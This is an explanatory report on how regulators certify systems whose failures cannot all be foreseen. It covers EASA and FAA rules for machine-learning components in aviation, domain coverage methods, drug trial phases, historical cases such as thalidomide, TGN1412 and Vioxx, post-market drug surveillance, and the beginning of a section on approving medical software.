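EASA's rules were still proposals in September 2026. The agency published the first set, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that it covers both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses six months later. A further proposal will adapt this general framework to particular fields, such as aerodromes.

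EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. This version extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations in which the human user may be "remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026).

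The international standard, numbered ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019 to produce it. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only supervised models that do not change in service, up to assurance level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and its study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

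The FAA is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting in service. The FAA will start with learned systems in less critical roles. In one project, the aerospace company Collins proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is classified as Level D because a pilot can ignore the recommendation. Collins described the network's domain, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper, which records what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations.

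This shows that a regulator and a company can agree on the evidence for a learned system, here for a function whose failure would have only minor effects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, make the broader claim that it proves existing processes can certify a learned system. They expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In September 2026, EASA gave Asian and Pacific regulators a list of its recent AI work, which included guidance, proposed rules and research but no approved product.

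The two regulators also disagree about what to examine. The FAA worries that the draft standard concentrates on how developers work and says too little about the model that will actually fly. It wants requirements and evidence for six properties of that model:

- precision, or how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- its behaviour inside and outside its domain
- its expected error when it makes predictions
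- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to small changes in input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

An interviewee in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* similarly argues that assessors should verify a feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety", whether or not it contains a neural network.

The FAA has good reason to be wary of process evidence, because nobody has established which of DO-178C's objectives make conventional software safe. A new list of objectives modelled on it would start with even less support. But direct measurements of a model depend on the inputs that testers choose. Under either regulator's approach, a company has to show that its data represent the conditions in which people will use the model. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026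 to bring their approval routes for advanced technologies closer together.

### Sorting the data a model may meet

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, who are helping to write the joint standard, propose one way to describe a domain in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. They sort data by where it lies relative to the domain's limits.

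Their example is a model used during take-off. Its domain has two variables: altitude, from sea level to 15,000 feet, and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound), from 0 to 0.4. The main categories are as follows:

| Category | Meaning | Example | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, away from its limits | Mach 0.2 at 5,000 feet | Good performance on data not used in training; monitoring for drift and weak spots |
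| Edge case | One variable at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level | Correct behaviour at the limit; monitoring of extreme values |
| Corner case | Several variables at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at sea level | The same, with extra training examples if needed |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.5 at sea level | Detection, and a switch to another function; later review of the domain |
| Inlier | Faulty data that look normal | 20,000 feet entered as 2,000 | Comparison with an independent source |
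| Novelty | Apparently normal data that differ in some way nobody included | A familiar speed and altitude in unusually warm air | A more thorough search for missing variables; checks on the output |

Some combinations of limits cannot occur. For example, an aircraft cannot begin its take-off run at 15,000 feet because no runway is that high, so Kaakai and colleagues treat that combination as an outlier.

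The category also depends on which part of the system receives the data. In the example, developers have too few records of take-offs below sea level to train the model on them, but the component that contains the model must work down to −1,300 feet. A take-off at −1,300 feet is therefore an outlier for the model but a normal input for the component, which has to pass it to another function.

An outlier can also reveal that the domain is too small. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant the model to cover them, its first cargo flights would expose a missing requirement, and the developers would have to extend the domain and collect more data.

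Novelties are harder to detect. The model in the example receives only speed and altitude, so it gives the same answer in cold air as in warm air, even if the correct answers differ. Monitoring speed and altitude will not reveal the problem. Kaakai and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring may be unable to detect such data, because engineers who knew what to look for would already have included it in the domain. A check on the model's output can help only if the answer is wrong enough to fall outside the permitted range.

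The novelty category therefore labels unlisted failures without providing a way to find them. Engineers can assign a case to it only after tests, a review of the domain or service experience has shown which variable was missing.

### Counting the cells in a domain

EASA expects the test data to cover the whole domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but it does not define the necessary level. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a strict definition. They divide the range of each variable into intervals, called bins, so that every combination of bins forms a cell in a grid. Coverage is the share of required cells that contain at least one test:

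coverage = covered cells / required cells.

The tests are complete only when this ratio equals 1.

The study applies the method to VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending. Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
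| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possibilities | 9 |

The full grid has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues first reduce the other aircraft's vertical speed to a single bin, because it flies level in all their scenarios. They also reduce the previous advice to a single bin, because it does not describe the positions or movement of the aircraft. That leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

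They then remove cells in which a collision seems impossible. An aircraft that climbs or descends at 3,200 feet per minute covers about 53 feet per second. If the other aircraft stays level, the two can come within 100 feet of each other vertically only if their present separation is no more than

100 + 53.3 × τ feet,

where τ is the number of seconds until they are closest. With ten seconds left, the limit is about 630 feet, so the method excludes an aircraft 1,000 feet above. Beyond 26 seconds, the limit exceeds 1,500 feet and excludes nothing. The method also drops encounters in which the vertical gap is already widening. Together, these rules remove 60.2 per cent of the cells and leave 76,416.

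The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36 per cent. After the exclusions, the data covered 2,001 of the 76,416 required cells, or 2.62 per cent. More than two-thirds of the cells the simulations had reached were therefore unnecessary under the method. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so a low figure was to be expected. The method is useful in practice because it lists the 74,415 required cells that remain uncovered, which engineers can turn into new tests.

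Stefani and colleagues state that their reduction keeps every combination relevant to safety, but this depends on its assumptions. Most of the reduction came from collapsing two variables, which made the grid 288 times smaller. The system uses its previous advice to keep its instructions consistent, so a test that follows "climb" may not show what happens in the same encounter after "descend". The other aircraft might also not fly level. If it too could descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit with ten seconds left would rise to about 1,170 feet, and a collision with the excluded aircraft 1,000 feet above would become possible. Stefani and colleagues note that engineers would have to change the formula in that case.

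Excluding widening encounters is harder to defend. Suppose a pilot is descending away from an aircraft 300 feet above, with 30 seconds until the two are closest, and a faulty network advises a climb. That advice could cause a collision, but the method does not require testing the cell that contains this encounter.

### What a full grid would leave out

Even if every cell contained a test, the network could still give bad advice. Each cell spans 30 feet of relative altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second, and a single data point covers it whether or not the network's advice was right. Setting *n* = 1 in the equation behind the rule of three, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, gives *p* = 0.95, so one successful random test in a cell can rule out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

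Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 faultless tests per cell, or 23 million for the reduced grid. That may be practical in simulation, but the coverage ratio would be the same as with one test per cell. Mathematical proofs can cover every point in a cell, but the methods are often hard to apply to large networks. Stefani and colleagues accept that their measure shows only which cells have been tested, and that evidence about the network's behaviour has to come from other methods.

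The grid also cannot reveal a missing variable. VerticalCAS's five variables describe an encounter with one other aircraft, so engineers could cover 100 per cent of the 55 million cells without testing an encounter in which a third aircraft is nearby. Similarly, a grid of cabin pressures and flight cycles would not have shown de Havilland that its Comet specimen differed from production aircraft, because it would have had no variable for earlier overloading.

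Adding every variable that might matter soon makes the grid unmanageable. One more variable with ten bins would turn 55 million cells into 553 million, and a domain with 20 such variables would have 10²⁰ cells. VerticalCAS is unusually simple because its inputs are a few numbers. The input to a runway detection system is a camera image, so people have to decide which features of the scene to use as variables. In an earlier report reviewed by Stefani and colleagues, EASA and Collins demonstrated their coverage check on only two categories, mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result by eye.

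Stefani and colleagues suggest that engineers testing larger systems combine related variables or test unlikely combinations less often, but they have not yet demonstrated their method on a larger system. Each simplification also requires someone to judge that the omitted distinctions do not matter.

### What a declared domain can do

EASA requires the applicant to show that the system works within a declared domain, rather than in all conditions, and to state what people should not use it for. Reviewers can then check whether the tests included conditions such as heavy rain or a low sun. During flight, a monitor can compare conditions with the declared limits and hand over to a conventional function or the crew when conditions fall outside them. After an incident, investigators can establish whether the system was being used as approved.

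Certifying a model within a declared domain improves on a general claim that the model is accurate. It deals well with outliers in the listed variables, provided the monitor works and the system has something safe to switch to. It does much less for novelties, because the monitor and the tests rely on the same list. If the list omits air temperature, no test will vary it deliberately and no monitor will check it. If an accident then happened on a hot day, the flight would still have been inside the declared domain and covered by the certificate.

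Pilots can notice problems that are not on the list, so they are the more important safeguard against such failures. EASA warns, though, that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A pilot has several minutes to consider a suggested cruising altitude and can safely ignore it, but may have only seconds to act on collision-avoidance advice, which is useful only if pilots normally follow it. The proposed guidance for Level 3 extends to operations with nobody on board or watching, where this safeguard is weakest or absent.

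Monitoring in service can eventually reveal a missing variable, which the developers can add to the domain before retraining the model. But retraining may change the model's answers in situations it used to handle well, because the same weights contribute to many answers. If it does, some of the experience gained with the old version will no longer apply. Repairing conventional software can have side effects too, but engineers can usually see which lines of code have changed.

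For now, the strongest protection is keeping learned components out of the most critical functions. This limits the harm from a wrong output even when nobody foresaw its cause. But someone must still rate the consequences of failure correctly, which Boeing failed to do with MCAS. A manufacturer that made the same mistake about a neural network could place it at Level C, where both EASA's guidance and the draft standard would allow it.

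## How are medicines approved when their harms may be unknown?

A drug company knows much less about the human body than an aircraft manufacturer knows about its aircraft. Doctors, for example, prescribed paracetamol for decades without knowing how it relieved pain. Medicines regulators therefore approve drugs without a complete list of the harms they could cause. Companies first test for known kinds of harm, such as damage to DNA. They then give the drug to a few people, later to hundreds and finally to thousands, and record whatever goes wrong. If the benefits outweigh the harms found by then, the regulator approves the drug and keeps looking for other harms.

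### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries later prescribed it for morning sickness. It seemed unusually safe because overdoses rarely killed anyone. But if a woman took it about three to five weeks after conception, it could stop her baby's arms and legs from forming properly. It injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy.

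Routine animal tests might not have revealed the danger, because rats and mice largely resist this effect of the drug. Doctors discovered it among their patients. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned Grünenthal in November 1961, and the company withdrew the drug within two weeks. In December, the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy had multiple severe abnormalities. He put the usual rate of abnormalities at about 1.5 per cent.

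The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), would not approve the drug. She objected mainly because the company's evidence of safety was weak and some patients in Britain had suffered nerve damage. She could block the drug without predicting the birth defects because the law already required the company to show that it was safe before selling it. In 1962, Congress also required companies to show in well-controlled studies that a drug works, and gave the FDA more control over trials on people.

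### A few people, then many

Companies usually test a drug in three phases before approval. Phase 1 trials give it to a small group, often of healthy volunteers, to find out which doses people tolerate. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in patients and help the company choose a dose. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. The following table uses typical numbers to show how likely each stage is to include at least one person who suffers a given harm:

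| Stage | People taking the drug | Harm that affects 1 user in 1,000 | Harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Phase 2 | 300 | 26% | 3% |
| Phase 3 | 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| On sale | 1,000,000 | virtually certain | virtually certain |

Drug trials enlarge the group of patients in stages, so the most common harms appear first, when they can hurt the fewest people, and nobody has to predict what they will be. An unknown reaction that affects half of all users will appear while only a few dozen people are taking the drug. One that affects 1 in 10,000 will probably not appear in the trials, and it will injure about 100 of the first million patients.

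### Comparing groups without knowing the cause

In most phase 3 trials, chance decides who gets the drug. Suppose that one person in ten carries a gene, unknown to science, that makes heart attacks more likely. If doctors chose the treatment, carriers might end up mostly in one group. If a computer assigns 2,000 people at random to two equal groups, each will contain about 100 carriers. The difference between the two numbers has a standard deviation of

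√(2 × 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 13,

so in 95 per cent of trials it will be no more than about 26. Randomisation balances diet, income and undiagnosed disease in the same way, along with characteristics that nobody has thought of. It works less well in small trials. With 50 people in each group, one could easily have eight carriers and the other three.

Investigators also record every adverse event, meaning any harm to a participant's health, whether or not the drug seems responsible. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* distinguishes these events from adverse reactions, which someone suspects the drug caused, and from unexpected reactions, which the approved label doesn't list. If doctors recorded only suspected reactions, they would probably leave out a heart attack in a 65-year-old smoker. But if 30 people in one group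 have heart attacks and only 15 in the other, the comparison points to a problem that no single case would reveal.

This protection matters most when experts are confident and wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors on the theory that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

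An independent monitoring board recommended stopping the two drugs early. Such boards are necessary because in many trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so they cannot see that one group is doing worse. The board's members, who have no stake in the product, periodically review each group's results and advise the sponsor whether to continue. Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect and the board checks five times for a difference that chance would produce only 5 per cent of the time, the risk of a false alarm is about 14 per cent. Boards therefore usually agree in advance to require stronger evidence at the early checks.

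The FDA has traditionally expected at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Xtalks' *FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring Platform Promises Streamlined Operations* (2026) reported that by early 2026 the agency had made a single trial the default for new drugs. One large trial can include as many patients as two smaller ones, but regulators can't see whether a second set of doctors and patients gets the same result.

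### The TGN1412 trial

Starting with a small group limits harm only if the members do not all receive a dangerous dose at once. The German company TeGenero designed the antibody TGN1412 to help regulate the immune system by activating T cells, a type of immune cell. On 13 March 2006, doctors at a private trials unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, first gave it to people.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes the trial, in which six healthy men received TGN1412 and two received a placebo. The infusions began ten minutes apart, so the last was due 70 minutes after the first. Headaches started 50 to 90 minutes after each man's infusion, by which time most of the group had received a dose. The drug had triggered a cytokine storm, a massive release of the proteins that immune cells use to signal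 to each other. Within 16 hours all six men were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, although two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. Surgeons had to amputate fingers and toes, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006).

Regulators found no contamination and no error in how the company made the drug or how doctors gave it. The animal studies had been a poor guide to its effects in people. The drug had temporarily raised the number of lymphocytes, the class of white blood cells that includes T cells, in animals, but in the volunteers lymphocytes almost vanished from the blood within eight hours. Suntharalingam and colleagues wrote that the animal studies had shown no cytokine release of this type. A later review, *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster*, argues that a low-level cytokine release in monkeys should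 have prompted more caution. In 2010, Eastwood and colleagues traced the different reactions to a group of T cells that carry the drug's target in people but not in the monkeys, a mismatch nobody had known to check for.

TeGenero had based the first dose on the largest amount that seemed harmless in monkeys, 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It gave the volunteers 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a five-hundredth as much. This looks cautious, but a different calculation gives a much less comfortable picture. The drug acts by attaching to receptors on T cells, and the share of receptors it fills is roughly

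*C* / (*C* + *K*),

where *C* is its concentration in the blood and *K* is the concentration that would fill half of them. At the volunteers' dose, *C* was about ten times *K*, so the drug would have filled about 10/11 of the receptors, or 91 per cent. A British expert group calculated 86 to 91 per cent. The laboratory measurements in *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later gave a lower figure of about 45 to 80 per cent, which is still a large effect for a first dose.

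The alternative is to begin with the smallest dose likely to have any effect. Sims calculated that 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of the dose the volunteers received, would have filled about 10 per cent of the receptors. This method relies on the developers understanding the drug's main target rather than on animals reacting as people do, so it gives less protection if the drug also acts on something else in the body.

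A simpler precaution that works without that knowledge is to give the first dose of a potentially high-risk drug to one person and wait for any reaction before treating anyone else. The expert group chaired by Gordon Duff recommended this, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. All six men had symptoms within about an hour and a half of their infusions, so waiting two hours after the first man's infusion would probably have spared the other five.

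Some harms build up over repeated doses, so waiting after the first dose does not catch them. In January 2016, volunteers in Rennes, France, took a new pain medicine from the Portuguese company Bial. Earlier groups had taken single doses without serious injury, but in a later group that took the drug daily, one man died and others suffered serious harm. This led the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to revise its 2007 guideline on first-in-human trials, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017). The new version, which took effect in February 2018, covers when to stop a trial, how to review data as they arrive and when to move to the next dose, according to the EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017). Sponsors must also describe what they do not know at each step and how they will handle the resulting risks.

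### What the trials miss

People may take a drug for decades, but trials rarely last that long. In the 1990s, regulators and companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed how many people should take a drug before approval if it is for long-term treatment of a condition that does not threaten life. Their guideline, ICH E1, appears in EMA's *Population Exposure* (1995):

| Length of treatment | People | What regulators expect to learn |
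|---|---|---|
| Any length | about 1,500 in total | The rate of harms that affect about 1% of users within three months |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | Whether common harms become more or less frequent, and whether delayed ones appear in 0.5% to 5% of users |
| One year | 100 | If no serious harm occurs, that its one-year rate is probably no more than 3% |

The 3 per cent figure comes from applying the rule of three to 100 people. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 users. Its time limits are based on evidence that most adverse reactions begin within a few months, although regulators acknowledged that information on timing was incomplete and that the figure of 100 people was largely a judgement. About a fifth of new medicines for long-term use have fallen short of the guideline's numbers.

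The guideline calls for larger or longer studies if animal tests or experience with a similar drug suggest a late or rare harm. Even if nobody suspects a particular harm, regulators may also ask for more patients when a drug's benefit is small or when healthy people will take it to prevent disease.

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, showed what such trials can miss. The FDA approved it in May 1999 as a painkiller that was supposed to be gentler on the stomach. The VIGOR trial, which Bombardier and colleagues published in 2000, compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach and bowel problems, but 0.4 per cent of patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those taking naproxen.

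Merck suggested that naproxen had prevented heart attacks. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. ICH E1 had noted in 1995 that comparing one active drug with another does not directly measure how often an event would happen without either drug.

The APPROVe trial was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier and colleagues reported in 2005 that 46 of the 1,287 patients taking rofecoxib had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 taking a placebo. Adjusted for time spent in the trial, the rates were 1.50 events per 100 patient-years on the drug and 0.78 on placebo. The researchers reported that the risk rose only after 18 months, but critics disputed this and a correction in 2006 weakened the claim.

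Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after the trial's safety monitoring board recommended stopping treatment. More than 80 million people had taken it. Graham and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The minimum numbers offered little protection against a harm this rare. Among 100 people treated for a year, rofecoxib would have raised the expected number of these events from about 0.8 to 1.5. A trial needs about 3,400 patient-years in each group, close to what APPROVe had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Some months before the approval, Garret FitzGerald and colleagues had reported that this type of drug suppresses a substance that helps prevent blood clots. Their finding gave a reason to worry about these events, but only a large comparison could show how many people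 the drug would injure.

Trials also leave out many of the people who later take a drug, usually including pregnant women and often people with several illnesses. VIGOR, for example, excluded patients taking aspirin to protect their hearts, so fewer of its participants were prone to heart attacks than patients in an ordinary clinic.

Companies can also study only a few of the possible drug combinations, since 1,000 medicines make nearly half a million pairs. Terfenadine, a hay-fever drug, had been on sale in the United States for five years when doctors described a dangerous heart rhythm in a woman taking it with the antifungal drug ketoconazole. Ketoconazole slows the breakdown of terfenadine, so terfenadine had built up in her blood.

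### How often new harms appear after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and public safety communications. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32 per cent) had at least one such event. For those drugs, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

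These figures show that approval often comes well before regulators have settled how to warn people about a drug. They do not count unlisted harms directly, because the FDA may issue a boxed warning about a danger the trials had already revealed, and a drug with no event may have a harm nobody has noticed. Some new warnings take much longer than four years. According to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, an earlier study found that only half of new boxed warnings appeared within seven years of a drug's introduction.

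Events were about twice as common among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of the 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 later had a safety action. This higher figure includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out. Only six of the 52 received a new boxed warning.

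In 2007, Congress gave the FDA more power to require safety studies after approval and ordered it to set up a system for monitoring drugs in use. In *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect among 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. The share with a safety action within five years of approval was 20.7 per cent for drugs approved before the law took effect and 14.4 per cent for later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a clear fall could have meant either safer drugs or weaker detection. Among drugs with an action in that period, the median time to it fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, which is consistent with quicker detection.

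### Looking for patterns in reports

Post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of reports of harm after a product goes on sale, still begins largely with doctors, patients and companies who notice a possible harm and tell the regulator. A single report rarely proves anything, so analysts look for a drug that accounts for an unusually large share of the reports of one kind of event.

The proportional reporting ratio measures this. Suppose that a database contains the following reports (the numbers are invented):

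| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

Liver failure makes up 4 per cent of the reports about drug X and 0.5 per cent of those about other drugs. The ratio is

(20 / 500) / (1,000 / 200,000) = 8.

Evans, Waller and Davis, who described the method in 2001, suggested investigating a combination of drug and event if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a sufficiently strong result on a statistical test. A computer can calculate the ratio for every drug and every recorded event, so nobody has to suspect liver failure in advance. However, each report has to use a standard name for the event, and if a drug causes a new, unnamed illness, reports of it may be scattered among several existing names.

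The database shows how many reports people sent but not how many patients took the drug without trouble, so a ratio of 8 does not mean that drug X makes liver failure eight times as likely. If drug X treats liver disease, some of its users would have developed liver failure anyway. Publicity can also distort the ratio. If a newspaper story tripled the number of liver-failure reports about drug X, the ratio would rise to about 22 even if no more patients were injured. Reports about an older drug that is well known for liver damage can hide a real problem with drug X. If the older drug added 9,000 liver-failure reports to the second row of the table, the ratio for drug X would fall to 0.84.

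Most adverse reactions never reach the database. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries found that a median of 94 per cent went unreported. At that rate, the 20 reports about drug X would represent more than 300 cases. Underreporting would not change the ratio if every kind of event were equally likely to go unreported, because both parts of each fraction would shrink in the same proportion. But doctors are more likely to report some events than others. Thalidomide's victims had injuries so unusual that a few cases stood out, while a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has much less reason to suspect a painkiller.

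On 11 March 2026, the FDA moved its drug reports to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which also covered products such as vaccines, medical devices and food. The new platform publishes reports as they arrive instead of every three months. According to PolicyRisk (2026), companies had to use an updated electronic reporting format from 1 October. These changes should help people find and compare reports, but they don't address unreported cases. Faster publication might make distortion by publicity more common.

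### Searching health records

The FDA's Sentinel system uses insurers' records, which are kept whether or not anyone suspects a drug of causing harm. Each participating insurer keeps its own data in a common format. The FDA sends every insurer the same program, and each runs it and returns summary results. In April 2024 the records covered 1.3 billion person-years and 128.7 million people who were still enrolled, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). Because the records include people who took a drug and stayed well, analysts can calculate a rate of harm, which they cannot do from reports of suspected harm alone.

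Most Sentinel studies test a suspicion that arose elsewhere. For example, FDA staff read about a baby whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low after treatment with nadolol, one of the heart drugs known as beta-blockers. Doctors were giving beta-blockers to children for various uses the FDA had not approved. Sentinel's records showed how many children were taking them and how often low blood sugar followed. Based on this and other evidence, the FDA approved new warnings for all beta-blockers.

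Sentinel can also support removing a restriction. Clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection, so the FDA had required doctors to document regular blood tests. It ended that requirement in June 2025 after reviewing Sentinel analyses and other data.

For many questions, though, insurance records lack the necessary detail. From 2016 to 2021, the FDA judged Sentinel's main analysis system insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns, according to a presentation by the Sentinel System (2024). Leaving aside pregnancy outcomes, the most common reason from 2022 to 2024 was missing clinical data such as laboratory results, which affected 60 concerns. For 25 concerns, the records did not cover patients for long enough, a particular problem with cancer. Having too few patients was a reason for only three.

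Having millions of patients does not make up for the loss of randomisation. Each group in a rofecoxib trial would have needed about 3,400 patient-years, which a million people taking a drug accumulate in little more than a day. But people who take a drug may be older or sicker than people who do not. Analysts must identify such differences and adjust for them, so they again depend on a list, this time of other possible causes of the harm. If the list omits smoking, or the records do not mention it, analysts may blame the drug for damage that cigarettes caused.

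The FDA has also begun to search Sentinel without a particular harm in mind. A program called TreeScan compares hundreds of diagnoses among users of a drug and flags those that occur unusually often. In 2022 the FDA tried it on three drugs, including semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss. The search flagged nausea, vomiting and other problems that doctors already knew about. The FDA now runs such searches routinely. By the end of 2024, only two had produced alerts that needed a formal follow-up, and the FDA closed both after an initial review. The method can detect known side effects, which suggests that it works, but it had not yet found a new one. The three pilot searches also excluded cancer and harms related to pregnancy, so they could not have detected birth defects like those caused by thalidomide.

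Across all its uses, Sentinel had completed 784 analyses since 2016 and contributed to 12 labelling changes and one withdrawal, according to the FDA. Many of the other analyses were useful because they gave regulators grounds to take no action on a drug.

### What has to stay true

Trials and surveillance can accumulate evidence about a drug because patients today take the same compound that trial participants took years ago. If the product changes unnoticed, the earlier evidence may not apply. In 2018, regulators discovered that some supplies of valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, contained an impurity that probably causes cancer. A manufacturer had changed its production process several years earlier. The original trials could not have revealed the danger, because the participants had not taken the contaminated version.

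A drug's use can also change after approval, even though the molecule stays the same. Approval specifies an intended use, but doctors in many countries may prescribe the drug to patients, or for illnesses, that the trials did not cover, as they did with beta-blockers for children.

Comparing two groups in a trial works best when a drug harms only the people who take it. Injuries then happen one at a time, and doctors can use the early cases to warn everyone else. Thalidomide harmed children whose mothers had taken it, so a trial that followed only the women would have missed the damage. Antibiotics promote resistant bacteria, which can infect people who never took the drugs. If those bacteria spread to both groups in a trial, the comparison will understate the harm.

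Regulators can accept some uncertainty at approval because they can revise the decision later. Alosetron, a treatment for severe irritable bowel syndrome in women, went on sale in the United States in 2000, and its maker withdrew it the same year after reports of bowel damage. The FDA allowed it back in 2002 under strict conditions, which it later removed after data from Sentinel and other sources showed no sign that the danger had grown. But stopping a drug does not undo the injuries it has already caused, so detecting harm quickly matters as much as being able to act on it. If a million new patients a year took a drug that seriously injured 1 in 10,000 of them, and the first warning came after 4.2 years, about 420 people would already have been hurt.

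## How is medical software approved when it will change after release?

The manufacturer of a program that reads X-rays may want to update the program every few months, as the company collects more images or hospitals buy new scanners. A new version may be better than the one the regulator examined, but it may also make mistakes that the old one did not. The FDA has long required a new application before any change that could significantly affect safety. It now also approves some future changes when it approves the original device.

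### Risk management under ISO 14971

Manufacturers usually begin with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. They state the device's intended use and any misuse they can reasonably foresee. They then list the hazards, trace how each could hurt somebody, and estimate how severe and likely that harm would be. If a risk exceeds the limit they have set, they first try to make the design itself safer, then add protection such as an alarm, and rely on warnings in the instructions only as a last resort.

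Consider software that examines chest X-rays and moves patients with misplaced feeding tubes to the top of a radiologist's queue. Suppose it misses 1 misplaced tube in 10, and that in 1 of every 20 such cases a nurse starts feeding before the radiologist has seen the image. (The numbers are invented.) The chance that the software misses a misplaced tube and a nurse then uses it is

1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200.

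The 1 in 10 figure comes from test images, so it may be wrong for a hospital with different patients or X-ray machines. Manufacturers often cannot estimate the probability of a software fault. The standard then requires them to list the possible consequences and assess the risk from those.

ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to collect information after the product goes on sale and check it for hazards they had not recognised. This requirement can address an unlisted failure only after somebody notices it.

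### Does equivalence supply service experience?

In the United States, most medical AI reaches the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer needs evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

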